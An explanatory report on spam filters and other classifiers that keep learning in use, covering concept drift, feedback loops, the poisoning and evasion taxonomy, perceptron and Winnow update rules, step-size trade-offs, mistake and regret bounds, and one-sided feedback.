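# Classifiers that learn from their own feedback under drift and attack

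## Classifiers that keep learning, and who can interfere with them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate email, or malware and harmless software. Some classifiers stay fixed after training, while others keep changing during use because their inputs change too. The most familiar example is the spam filter, and a very simple one is enough to introduce the parts of such a classifier.

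Suppose a spam filter keeps a table of words and gives each word a *weight*, a number for how strongly its presence counts towards spam. Negative weights count towards legitimate mail. Each word is a *feature*, a property of the input that the filter can check for. When a message arrives, the filter adds up the weights of the words in it to get the message's *score*, Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of word i and xᵢ is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise. If the score exceeds a fixed *threshold*, the filter sends the message to the spam folder.

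Suppose "claim" has weight +0.8, "prize" +2.0 and "meeting" −1.5, every other word has weight zero, and the threshold is 1. The email "Claim your raffle prize after the meeting" scores 1.3 and goes to the spam folder. If a colleague sent it, this is a *false positive*, a legitimate message that the filter treats as spam. A *false negative* is the opposite error, spam that reaches the inbox. If the recipient finds the message and marks it as legitimate, the filter subtracts 0.2 from each of the three weights. The same email would then score 0.7 and reach the inbox. But the correction also lowers the score of every other email that shares these words, including real prize scams.

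A filter that makes such changes every day, after one message or a small batch, performs *online updates*. Real filters are more elaborate. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, uses the open-source filter SpamBayes as its test case. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines these scores into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one scoring above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything between is "unsure". The unsure category makes errors harder to count, because a filter is of little use to someone who still has to sort a lot of unsure mail by hand.

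### The loop and its feedback

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, describe a classifier that keeps learning as repeating a cycle of predicting, diagnosing and updating. When an input Xₜ arrives at time t, the current model Lₜ predicts a label ŷₜ. The true label yₜ arrives some time later, and the system measures the error. For the next input, the system either keeps the current model or uses the pair (Xₜ, yₜ) to produce a new one, Lₜ₊₁.

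In practice, feedback often comes late, so the classifier processes many new messages with its old weights before the first correction arrives. Some systems update in batches. Nelson and colleagues, for example, assume an organisation that retrains its filter periodically, for instance weekly, on everybody's mail.

The larger difficulty is that the cycle requires the true label. Gama and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would need the classifier if correct labels were easy to get. So most systems update on something easier to get. In this report, *feedback* means whatever the classifier treats as the correct answer, whether or not it is correct.

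The best feedback is a true label from someone who has examined the case. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, the predominant way to cope with change in that field is to have experts periodically label some new samples, then retrain the classifier with those samples added. Researchers call this *active learning* because the system chooses which samples to have labeled. The drawback is the cost of the experts' time.

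User reports cost the operator almost nothing. When a user moves a message out of the spam folder or presses the "report spam" button, the filter uses that action as a label. These reports cover only the messages that users bother to report, and those users may be mistaken or lying.

The cheapest source of labels is the classifier's own output. A *pseudo-label* is a label that a model produces and a later update treats as true, and updating a classifier on its own pseudo-labels is called *self-training*. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists pseudo-labels among the established ways to keep intrusion detectors current when human annotations are sparse. Earlier, *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) proposed a group of classifiers that could detect a possible decline in its performance and retrain itself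 without manual intervention, because gathering and labelling new data is expensive.

### Where the classifier influences its own feedback

In a working system, the classifier's decisions affect its own feedback in three ways, unlike in the textbook cycle, where the labels come from outside and don't depend on the classifier.

**Which cases get a label.** Users typically read most or all of their inbox but, as Nelson and colleagues note, rarely if ever open the spam folder. They therefore report spam that reaches the inbox (false negatives) but usually don't report legitimate messages sent to the spam folder (false positives). This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which feedback exists only for cases where the classifier made a particular decision. Active learning has a version of this problem because the experts examine only the samples that the system selects.

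**What label a case gets.** A pseudo-label is the classifier's own prediction, so the classifier fully determines it. If it wrongly files a bank's notices as spam and then trains on that verdict, the words in those notices gain weight and the next notice gets an even higher spam score. *Self-poisoning* is the build-up of errors that can follow, with no attacker involved. This can happen even if nobody chose self-training. If the designers count every message that nobody complained about as correctly sorted, including those in the spam folder, the filter's verdicts on those messages become labels.

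**How people respond to the decisions.** Senders change what they write when a filter blocks their mail. For example, an honest shop might drop the word "free" from its newsletter, while a spammer might misspell it. Malware authors adapt methodically. *Trident* cites a finding that they often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the results and revise the code until no scanner flags it. When deploying a model changes the data it later receives, researchers call this *performative prediction*. Even if the labels are accurate, the classifier influences its own training data, because a classifier with different weights would have received different messages.

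### Concept drift

Even without any such influence the data would change. *Concept drift* is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. The formal definition uses the joint distribution p(X, y), which gives the probability of meeting input X together with correct label y. Drift has occurred between times t₀ and t₁ if p(X, y) at t₀ differs from p(X, y) at t₁ for at least some X. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a review of attack detection, uses the standard factorisation

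p(X, y) = p(y | X) · p(X)

to show where the change can sit. The factor p(X) says how common each kind of input is. The factor p(y | X) says how likely each label is to be the correct one for a given input.

A change in the inputs alters p(X). For example, a company opens an office in Lisbon and half of its legitimate mail now arrives in Portuguese, but what its staff consider spam hasn't changed. A change in the correct label alters p(y | X). For example, a woman subscribes to a travel newsletter while planning a holiday, then considers the same, identically worded newsletter spam once she is home. Researchers call the first case *virtual drift* and the second *real drift*, though Gama and colleagues list several conflicting meanings that earlier authors gave to "virtual drift". Writers also differ on whether real drift requires p(X) to stay the same. The 2024 review defines it that way,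 whereas Gama and colleagues allow p(X) and p(y | X) to change together, which is surely more common in a mailbox.

The distinction matters because only one of the two changes can be detected from unlabelled mail. Portuguese words appear in the messages themselves, but the traveller's change of mind can be detected only through feedback.

Changes in the inputs can make a spam filter less accurate even if p(y | X) stays the same. A perfect rule for telling spam from legitimate mail would stay perfect, but a real filter only has weights for words that appeared in its training mail, and it has almost none for Portuguese words.

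Drift also varies in pace. It can happen suddenly or in small steps, it can alternate between an old state and a new one, and old states can return. An isolated strange message is an outlier, which Gama and colleagues do not count as drift, and a filter that makes large changes to its weights in response to one is fitting noise. But when a strange message arrives, nobody can be sure whether it is an outlier or the first of thousands like it.

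### Drift that depends on the classifier

The Lisbon office would have opened regardless of which filter the company used, but spammers react to the filter they face. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) take the term *adversarial drift* from *Approaches to adversarial drift* (2013) by Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, and define it by three features. First, only the malicious class changes. Second, the change depends on the deployed classifier, since the adversary studies it before trying to get past it. Third, the change is intended to defeat that classifier, so it counts as adversarial drift only if the classifier's performance falls.

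The last condition is a little odd from the point of view of someone running a filter, who would like to know about failed attempts as well. The dependence on the classifier is the mark that does most of the work. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write it down in a way that makes the break with ordinary statistics plain. Many learning methods assume *stationarity*: the data the classifier meets in use comes from the same distribution as the data it trained on. Barreno and colleagues replace this assumption with a game. The defender trains a classifier f on a dataset X. The attacker then picks a procedure A, and the distribution of the data in use becomes

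P_E = A(X, f).

So f appears in the formula for its own future inputs. When a better filter replaces the old one, the mail changes in response, so the old mail is a poor guide to how well the new filter will do. Attackers rarely know X and f completely, and the formula doesn't specify how much they know. They can learn more by *probing*, which means sending test messages and watching what happens to them.

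Adversarial drift can take either of the forms above. A spammer who writes "pr1ze" for "prize" changes the inputs. Copying the wording of genuine bank notices is worse because it changes p(y | X), so that text that used to be reliably legitimate is now sometimes spam.

Two papers draw different conclusions from the drift's dependence on f. Sethi and Kantardzic see some leverage for the defender, because if the drift depends on the classifier, whoever designs the classifier has some control over which drifts are possible. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic, is more pessimistic. It argues that a defence that waits to measure drift before reacting always lags behind an opponent who chooses when the change happens. Both points can be true, since the first concerns designing the classifier and the second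 concerns running it.

### Evasion, poisoning and a map of attacks

*Evasion* means altering an input so that the current classifier gets it wrong. *Poisoning* means supplying examples so that the classifier's next updates make it worse or serve the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. These stages overlap when a classifier keeps training after it is deployed. For example, an email can get past a filter and then change the filter's weights when it is used as a training example.

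Poisoning a spam filter often requires only an email account. Nelson and colleagues assume an attacker who can write anything in the body of a message but cannot freely choose the headers. He also cannot choose the label, because the filter always trains on his messages as spam. His messages can still reach the training set in several ways. If the organisation retrains on all its mail, they are included. If someone labels the training set by hand, that person will correctly mark them as spam and include them. If the filter trains only on its mistakes, he may be able to design messages that it misclassifies. These messages can do harm even when every label is correct, because the attacker has chosen which words appear under the spam label.

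To sort the possibilities, Nelson and colleagues use a taxonomy with three axes, which Barreno and colleagues set out in full.

- *Influence* is about access to training. A *causative* attack alters the data from which the classifier learns. An *exploratory* attack leaves training alone and exploits the weaknesses that the classifier already has.
- *Security violation* is about the error the attacker wants. An *integrity* attack produces false negatives, so that spam gets through. An *availability* attack denies people the use of the system, usually by way of false positives that block legitimate mail.
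- *Specificity* is about breadth. A *targeted* attack concerns one particular message or kind of message, an *indiscriminate* attack a wide class of them.

The axes are independent, which gives eight combinations. The email examples below adapt those of Nelson, Barreno and their colleagues.

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, integrity** | Send harmless messages built from the words of one planned spam, so that the filter learns to let that spam through | Do the same for a campaign with many variants, any of which will do |
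| **Causative, availability** | Send spam full of a competitor's company and product names, so that the filter blocks the competitor's bid | Send spam full of everyday vocabulary, so that the filter blocks ordinary mail |
| **Exploratory, integrity** | Reword one chosen spam until it passes | Try changes on many spams and use whichever pass |
| **Exploratory, availability** | Forge one victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the victim's inbox | Do this to any of several inboxes |

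The top left cell is the least obvious, and Barreno and colleagues give an example. Before sending the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", a spammer can send the same words as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A person reads the second version as a warning about shopping. A filter that ignores word order cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns to accept the warning, it will also accept the pitch.

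The two causative rows are poisoning, and the exploratory integrity row is evasion. The attacks in the bottom row are neither, and they have little to do with machine learning. Barreno and colleagues note that such attacks on the learning component itself are uncommon. Vassilev and colleagues add a goal that the table leaves out, privacy, where the attacker wants to extract information about the model or its training data.

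The map does not show how much updating a defender should want. A filter with frozen weights is immune to self-poisoning and to every attack in the causative half of the table. But it goes out of date, at a speed its opponents partly control, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it indefinitely. A filter that updates can close that gap within a week or a day if its feedback is sound, but some of that feedback comes from careless users, spammers and the filter's own earlier verdicts. Barreno and colleagues write that machine learning's adaptability is "also a vulnerability". Whether going out of date or learning from bad feedback is the greater danger is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a filter that trains on checked labels and one that trains on its own guesses.

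## How feedback changes the weights when the labels are true

Suppose every message gets a correct label, which rules out self-poisoning and lying users. The filter still has to keep up with changing mail, partly because spammers change it, and it will make mistakes. For this simplified case, there are precise update rules and theorems about how many mistakes they can lead to.

### Counting words

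In SpamBayes, a word's score plays the part of the feature weight. Nelson and colleagues give the formula for a word w:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain w. P(w) is the share of spam emails that contain w, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate emails that contain w. A word that appears in the same share of spam and legitimate emails gets 0.5, even if the mailbox holds far more spam.

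Rare words need special treatment, because a word that has occurred once, in a spam message, gets P(w) = 1. SpamBayes therefore mixes P(w) with a prior guess x:

f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))]·x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))]·P(w)

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s is the number of emails the prior guess counts as. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the word that occurred once gets 0.75. After a hundred occurrences, the prior has little effect.

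SpamBayes then combines the scores of a message's most significant words using Fisher's method, which pools the results of independent tests. The message's score is (1 + H − S)/2, where H is close to 1 if the words point to spam and S is close to 1 if they point to legitimate mail. Raising a word's score never lowers the message's score.

Suppose a filter has trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails. "Invoice" occurs in 10 of the spam emails and 90 of the legitimate ones, so its score is 10,000 / (10,000 + 90,000) = 0.10. Then spammers start sending fake invoices. The filter receives 200 new spam emails containing the word, and somebody labels them all correctly. N_S, the number of spam emails, rises to 1,200, and N_S(w), the number of those containing "invoice", rises to 210. The word's score becomes 210,000 / (210,000 + 108,000) = 0.66.

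The update is correct because 210 of the 300 emails that contain "invoice" are spam. But it also raises the spam score of a genuine invoice whose only other informative word is "attached", a word with a score of 0.20. Under Fisher's method, this message scored 0.07 before the campaign and scores 0.39 afterwards. That is above the 0.15 limit for legitimate mail, so the filter classifies the invoice as "unsure", although its sender has changed nothing.

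Old counts also keep affecting the score. If the campaign ends and the next 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails use "invoice" at the original rates, the score falls only to 0.53. A filter with a longer history changes more slowly in both directions. If it had started with ten times as much mail of each kind, the same 200 messages would have raised the score from 0.10 to only 0.25. Every email counts equally, however old it is, so each new one affects the score less than the one before. That is sensible if the mail never changes. Otherwise the filter has to discard or discount old mail, and someone has to decide how fast.

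### Correcting the weights directly

The other common approach is to store the weights and adjust them after each message. The oldest rule of this kind is the *perceptron*, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) presents it as a short loop. Here x is the list of a message's features, w is the list of weights, w·x is the score Σ wᵢxᵢ, and the label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

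1. Receive x and predict the sign of w·x.
2. Receive the true label y.
3. If the prediction was wrong, replace w by w + ηyx. Otherwise leave w alone.

η is the *step size*. With word features, the third step adds η to the weight of every word in a spam message that got through, and subtracts η from the weight of every word in a legitimate message that the filter blocked. The threshold can be one more weight, on a feature that is always present. The correction to the raffle email in the previous section was almost a perceptron update with η = 0.2. A true perceptron would also have lowered the weights of "your", "raffle", "after" and "the", because nothing in its update identifies which word caused the error.

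A perceptron learns nothing from a message that it classifies correctly by a hair. *Online gradient descent* does. The designer chooses a loss function ℓₜ(w), which measures how badly the weights w do on message t, and the algorithm moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces this loss fastest:

wₜ₊₁ = Π[wₜ − η∇ℓₜ(wₜ)]

The gradient ∇ℓₜ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If a step takes the weights outside the permitted range, Π moves them to the nearest permitted point. The theory requires *convex* losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate dips where the algorithm could get stuck.

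With the logistic loss, a common choice, the filter converts its score into a probability p that the message is spam. The update then adds η(1 − p) to the weight of each word in a spam message and subtracts ηp from the weight of each word in a legitimate one. If the filter gives a fake invoice a spam probability of 0.1, the weight of every word in it rises by 0.9η. Once the filter gives such messages a probability of 0.95, each further one adds only 0.05η. The perceptron update is also gradient descent, with a loss that is zero whenever the prediction is right.

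Unlike both of these rules, which add and subtract, Nick Littlestone's *Winnow* algorithm (1988) multiplies the weights. In one version, all weights start at 1 and the filter marks a message as spam if its score reaches a fixed threshold, for example the number of words in the vocabulary. After a missed spam, the filter doubles the weight of every word in the message, and after a false positive it halves those weights. Five missed fake invoices raise the weight of "invoice" from 1 to 32, while a perceptron with step size 1 would raise it from 0 to 5.

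Winnow suits problems where only a few of very many features matter. If a message is spam exactly when it contains at least one of k telltale words, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to k times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so a huge vocabulary does little harm. But Winnow can be slow to adapt to drift. Twenty halvings reduce a word's weight to about a millionth, and if the word later becomes a sign of spam, it takes twenty missed spams to bring the weight back to 1. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, mention a remedy by Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth for a related algorithm, weighted majority, which takes a vote among several predictors. Littlestone and Warmuth keep every weight above a lower limit, so that a predictor with a bad record can recover. If the correct answer changes m times, their proven upper bound on the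 number of mistakes grows by about a factor of m.

### Choosing the step size

All of these rules except plain counting have a number that sets how much one message changes the weights. Choosing that number involves a trade-off.

Let the filter track one quantity, its estimate m of some average. Each observation z equals the current true average plus random noise of variance s², and the update is

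m ← m + η(z − m)

Now let the true average rise by v at every step. The estimate falls behind until the gap reaches v/η. At that distance each update closes, on average, η·(v/η) = v, which is as far as the average moves, so the gap stays put. A larger η makes it smaller. But a larger η also copies more of the noise into the estimate, and for small η the variance from this source is about ηs²/2. The average squared error is therefore about

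(v/η)² + ηs²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best step size, η = (4v²/s²)^(1/3). For v = 0.001 and s = 1, η is about 0.016.

| Step size η | Error from lag, (v/η)² | Error from noise, ηs²/2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0000 | 0.0005 | 1.0005 |
| 0.005 | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| 0.016 | 0.0039 | 0.0080 | 0.0119 |
| 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0250 | 0.0254 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |

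In this example, a step size that is too small does much more harm than one that is too large. The step sizes at the top and bottom of the table both differ from the best one by more than a factor of ten, but the small one gives ten times the error of the large one. Even the best step size leaves a typical error of about 0.11 (the square root of 0.0119), which more data does not reduce. With η = 0.016, an observation loses half its influence after 43 further steps, so the estimate always depends mainly on a modest stretch of recent data.

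The formula is hard to use because it requires knowing v in advance. If the drift becomes eight times as fast, the best step size becomes four times as large, and spammers, who partly control v, have no reason to keep it constant. Machine learning practitioners usually set such a number by trying several values on held-out data, but Orabona (2019) points out in *Online Learning* that this makes no sense in a strictly online setting, where the algorithm passes once through a single stream of data. An operator can replay last year's mail with different step sizes, but that finds the best value for last year's drift. A larger step also gives each poisoned message more influence.

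### The perceptron's mistake bound

The best-known guarantee for any of these rules is about the perceptron, and Albert Novikoff proved it in 1962. It has two conditions. The length of every feature list, ‖x‖, is at most r. And there is some fixed list of weights v that classifies every message correctly with room to spare, so that y(v·x)/‖v‖ ≥ ρ for every message. The number ρ is the *margin*. Then the perceptron, starting from zero weights, makes at most

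r²/ρ²

mistakes, on a stream of any length and in any order.

The proof that Mohri and Rostamizadeh give is short. Take η = 1 and follow the length of w in two ways:

- Each mistake adds yx to w, which moves w by at least ρ in the direction of v. After M mistakes the length of w is therefore at least Mρ.
- Each mistake adds at most r² to the squared length of w. The squared length of w + yx is ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖², and the middle term cannot be positive, because the filter got the message wrong. So after M mistakes the length of w is at most r√M.

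Both can be true only if Mρ ≤ r√M, which means M ≤ r²/ρ².

If no email has more than 100 distinct words, r is 10. With a margin of 0.5, the perceptron makes at most 400 mistakes, no matter how many messages it processes. With a margin of 0.1, the limit is 10,000.

Real mail breaks the second condition. When a spammer copies the exact wording of a genuine invoice, the same x arrives once with y = +1 and once with y = −1, and no weights get both right. The traveller who tires of her newsletter produces the same contradiction without any attacker. Mohri and Rostamizadeh also give bounds for this case, one of which is

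M ≤ (r/ρ + √L)²

for every ρ > 0 and every list of weights u of length at most 1. L is the *hinge loss* of u, summed over the messages on which the perceptron made a mistake. A message costs u nothing if u classifies it correctly with margin ρ, and otherwise costs 1 − y(u·x)/ρ. For r/ρ = 20 and L = 0 this gives back the old limit of 400. For L = 1,000 it gives about 2,665.

The bound on the number of mistakes now depends on how well some fixed weights could have done. Any weights have a combined hinge loss of at least 2 on each contradictory pair of invoices. If such pairs keep coming, L keeps growing, and so does the bound. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) likewise observes that, without separability, the bounds for perceptrons with more than two classes increase with the number of training examples.

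### Regret against fixed weights

Most of the modern theory makes this comparison explicit. *Regret* is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of some comparison weights u:

Regret(u) = Σ ℓₜ(wₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u)

We can choose u after seeing the whole stream. An algorithm has "no regret" if, for every fixed u, its total loss minus that of u grows more slowly than the number of messages T. As T grows, its average loss per message then approaches that of u or falls below it.

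Orabona introduces the idea with a guessing game. In every round an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. The player guesses the average of all the numbers so far. The player's regret is their total loss minus the total loss of the best single guess. After T rounds it is at most 4 + 4 ln T, which is about 59 for a million rounds. This holds for every sequence of numbers, even if the adversary sees each guess before choosing.

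That is a strong defence against an opponent only in the sense that the player does about as well as the best fixed guess, and sometimes every fixed guess is bad. If the adversary plays 0 for 500,000 rounds and then 1 for another 500,000, the running average adjusts very slowly after the change, and the player's total loss is about 250,000. The best fixed guess, 0.5, has the same loss, so the regret is close to zero. An estimate with a constant step size of 0.1 would have had a total loss of about 7. SpamBayes's word counts are similar to the running average and have the same weakness.

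Late feedback weakens the guarantee. If every label arrives τ messages after the prediction, the best achievable regret for general convex losses grows as √(τT) instead of √T. A delay of 100 messages, which is less than a day's mail in most organisations, makes the bound ten times as large.

### Regret against weights that move

A fairer opponent for a drifting stream is a sequence of weights u₁, …, u_T that may change at every message. The *dynamic regret* is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of this sequence. Without some restriction the comparison would be hopeless, since the sequence could fit each message perfectly. The bounds therefore depend on the sequence's *path length*, the total distance that the comparison weights travel:

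P_T = Σ ‖uₜ − uₜ₋₁‖

If the weights never move, P_T is zero and dynamic regret is ordinary regret, as *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) notes.

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth studied an early form of the problem in the 1990s. In their setting the algorithm combines the advice of several forecasters, and the best forecaster changes from time to time. Their Fixed Share algorithm (1998) uses multiplicative updates but also redistributes a small share of the total weight in every round, so that no forecaster's weight sinks too low to recover. The extra loss depends mainly on the number of switches. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, analysed gradient descent against comparison weights that move. Its dynamic regret, in the form that *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025)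 gives, is at most of the order of

(1 + P_T)/η + ηT

This is the same trade-off as before. The first term is the regret from lagging behind, which shrinks as the step size grows, and the second is the regret from overreacting. The best step size is of order √((1 + P_T)/T), which gives regret of order √(T(1 + P_T)).

*Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) restates the result with constants, because charging a battery under changing prices is a problem of the same form. Let D be the largest distance between two permitted lists of weights and G the largest possible gradient, and let P be the path length plus 1. Then the dynamic regret is at most

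5D²P/(2η) + ηTG²/2

With D = G = 1, a million messages and the best step size, this is at most √(5PT). For comparison weights that stay fixed (P = 1), the bound is about 2,200, or 0.002 per message. It rises to about 22,000, or 0.02 per message, for P = 100, and to about 0.7 per message for P = 100,000. In this example, the losses of two sets of weights on a message never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 0.7 guarantees almost nothing. A filter can do nearly as well as comparison weights that move slowly or rarely, and no stronger guarantee is possible.

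### How much drift is too much

A regret bound can be large because the analysis was loose. Helmbold and Long look for a limit that applies to every possible algorithm. In their model, messages come at random from a fixed distribution, and an adversary chooses a sequence of correct labelling rules, where consecutive rules may disagree on at most a fraction Δ of messages. The learner receives the true label after every prediction. Helmbold and Long ask how large Δ can be if the learner's error rate is to stay at or below ε.

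For rules of the kind a weighted sum and a threshold can express, with n features, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if

Δ > e⁴ε²/n

where e is 2.718…, so e⁴ is about 55. (The theorem covers error rates up to 1/e², or about 13.5%.) For a filter with 10,000 word features and a target error of 5%, the limit is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. That looks tiny, but it is the change between one message and the next. Over 10,000 messages it adds up to as much as 14% of all mail changing class. Halving the target error divides the tolerable drift by four.

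A rough argument explains the square. Learning n weights to an error of ε takes roughly n/ε examples. While the filter collects them, the correct rule can shift by up to Δ·n/ε. If that shift exceeds ε, the older examples are too outdated for the learner to reach that error. So Δ must stay below roughly ε²/n.

Helmbold and Long's impossibility proof uses the example of a water truck driving along a dusty road. The truck is either spraying or empty, with equal probability, and an observer has to guess whether randomly chosen spots on the road are wet. Spots ahead of the truck are dry. The observer has an even chance of being right about the first chosen spot behind it, and then learns whether the truck is spraying. With n trucks on n roads, the observer has to make n such guesses. No strategy can beat chance on them, because the observer can't tell whether a truck is spraying until they see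 a spot it has passed. A filter also has to guess at the first message of each new kind.

Helmbold and Long also show that a simple method comes close to the limit. It keeps only the most recent examples, a number proportional to (d/ε)·log(1/ε), and uses the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. The *VC dimension* d measures how flexible a class of rules is, and it equals n + 1 for weighted sums with a threshold. This method tolerates drift up to a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). According to *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015), Philip Long later removed the logarithm from this bound, so the best known general method and the limit for weighted sums now differ only by a constant factor.

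Collecting more data does not solve the problem. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) stresses that error bounds under drift should not be expected to shrink to zero as the sample grows, because they depend on how far apart the old and new distributions are.

### When nobody knows the drift rate

The best step size, window of recent examples and achievable regret all depend on the drift rate, which the operator doesn't know. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* calls the optimal tuning infeasible for this reason. Much of the recent work develops methods that don't require knowing the drift rate.

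The standard approach is to run several copies of the algorithm side by side, each with its own step size. A second algorithm gives more weight to the copies whose losses have been low. If each step size is double the one before, eleven copies cover the range from 0.001 to 1, so the method needs little extra computation. With exact gradients, it achieves the optimal order of dynamic regret, √(T(1 + P_T)), without needing P_T as an input.

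Recent papers extend the idea to settings with poorer information. *Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity* (2026) treats *bandit* feedback, where the algorithm learns only the loss of the choice it made and never sees the gradient. Here too, a layer that combines several step sizes gives a bound that grows with √(1 + P_T), up to logarithmic factors, without needing to know the path length in advance. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) deals with gradients that are occasionally wildly wrong. It leaves open whether an algorithm that doesn't know the path length must have an extra factor in its bound that grows with that length.

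*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an earlier result for classification. Its algorithm adapts to the data without estimating the drift explicitly, and its error is almost as low as that of an algorithm that knows the size of the drift in advance. It can do better than an algorithm set up with a loose upper limit on the drift, because that algorithm assumes more drift than there is and discards useful data. The result assumes that observations are independent, but the near-identical messages in a spam campaign are not.

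*Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) simulates repeated choices among options whose rewards rise and fall in cycles of unknown length. The goal is to switch only when the best option on average changes. A fixed short window reacted quickly but mistook ordinary cycles for real change, while a fixed long window avoided this mistake but reacted slowly. A policy that tries windows of doubling length also avoided the mistake, and on average it noticed real changes 27% faster than the long window. These are bandits with regular, artificial cycles, so the result is weak evidence about mail. The useful but modest gain fits the theory that adaptive methods remove the need to guess the drift rate but can't beat the limits that apply when it is known.

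### What the guarantees mean against an opponent

The perceptron bound and the regret bounds hold for inputs that an adversary has chosen. Novikoff's proof of the perceptron bound uses the length of x, the margin and the fact that the filter made a mistake. It uses no probability, so the bound holds whether the messages came from a random process or from someone who had studied the weights.

Some of the other results assume a weaker opponent, one who cannot adapt to the filter's verdicts. Helmbold and Long's adversary fixes the whole sequence of labelling rules before the first message arrives, and *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* likewise fixes the losses in advance. The impossibility result also holds against a spammer who can adapt, because that spammer can always ignore the verdicts, but the guarantees of good performance may not hold.

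Even the bounds that do cover the spammer are modest, because they only limit how much worse the filter does than the best fixed rule. If the filter could see only the word "invoice", letting through all of the 300 emails that contain it would cause 210 errors, and blocking them all would cause 90. Blocking is therefore the best fixed rule, and a filter that blocked all 300 from the start would have zero regret, even though it lost all 90 genuine emails. A designer could change the best rule by penalizing false positives more heavily in the loss function, but the spammer's copying would still have made every available rule worse. Regret doesn't measure that damage, because the comparison weights suffer it too.

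The comparison is also slightly artificial, because regret evaluates the comparison weights on the mail that actually arrived, and spammers facing those weights would have written different mail. Low regret means that the filter did nearly as well on that mail as the comparison weights would have, but it does not rule out that another filter would have received mail that was easier to classify.

Everything so far has relied on true labels, but the theorems hold even when the labels are false. The y in the formulas is whatever the filter receives as the correct answer. If it receives false labels, the theorems guarantee that it will agree with them nearly as often as the best weights could. Had the filter labelled the 200 fake invoices itself while "invoice" was still at 0.10, it might well have trained on them as legitimate mail with very little regret. The rules also require a label for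 every message, which selective labels don't provide. As Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi notes in the foreword to Orabona's book, the best possible regret depends on which feedback the learner gets.

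## How a classifier's decisions shape the data it learns from

With selective labels, a spam filter learns that it has blocked legitimate mail only if the recipient looks in the spam folder. How often people look is uncertain, and the figures are old. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor and Fingal (2007) report that users of Google's filter rarely feel the need to check their spam folder. They take this as a sign that the filter seldom blocks legitimate mail, although people who don't look can't know that. Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to the security magazine's website, of whom 52% said they regularly checked the folder and 12% said they never did. These visitors are presumably more careful than most people, but nearly half of them did not check regularly.

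### Learning from one side only

According to *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, such feedback can cripple the perceptron. The perceptron's update rule lowers weights only after a false positive, so without corrections from the spam folder, the weights can only rise.

In the earlier filter, "meeting" had weight −1.5, the threshold was 1 and each correction changed a weight by 0.2. If the filter misses thirteen spam messages that mention a meeting and otherwise contain only unfamiliar words, the corrections raise the weight to 1.1. The filter then blocks a colleague's note about a meeting unless other words in it have negative weights. With full feedback, the first such error would lower the weight to 0.9, but with one-sided feedback nothing lowers it.

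Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, gave this problem its standard form. The name fits because the surest way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite it. In the version in *Apple Tasting* (2023), an adversary starts each of T rounds by picking an input x and its correct label y, which is 0 or 1. The learner sees x and predicts a label, but sees y only if it predicted 1. For a spam filter, predicting 1 means delivering the message. If one rule in a known set is always right, the set counts as learnable when some algorithm's expected number of mistakes grows more slowly than T.

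A filter that always follows its best guess can fail this test. Suppose mail comes in many recognisable kinds and exactly one kind is legitimate, but the filter doesn't know which. With full feedback, it can block everything until the first correction, so it makes one mistake. If it does the same with apple-tasting feedback, it never gets a correction, so it makes T mistakes if all T messages are legitimate.

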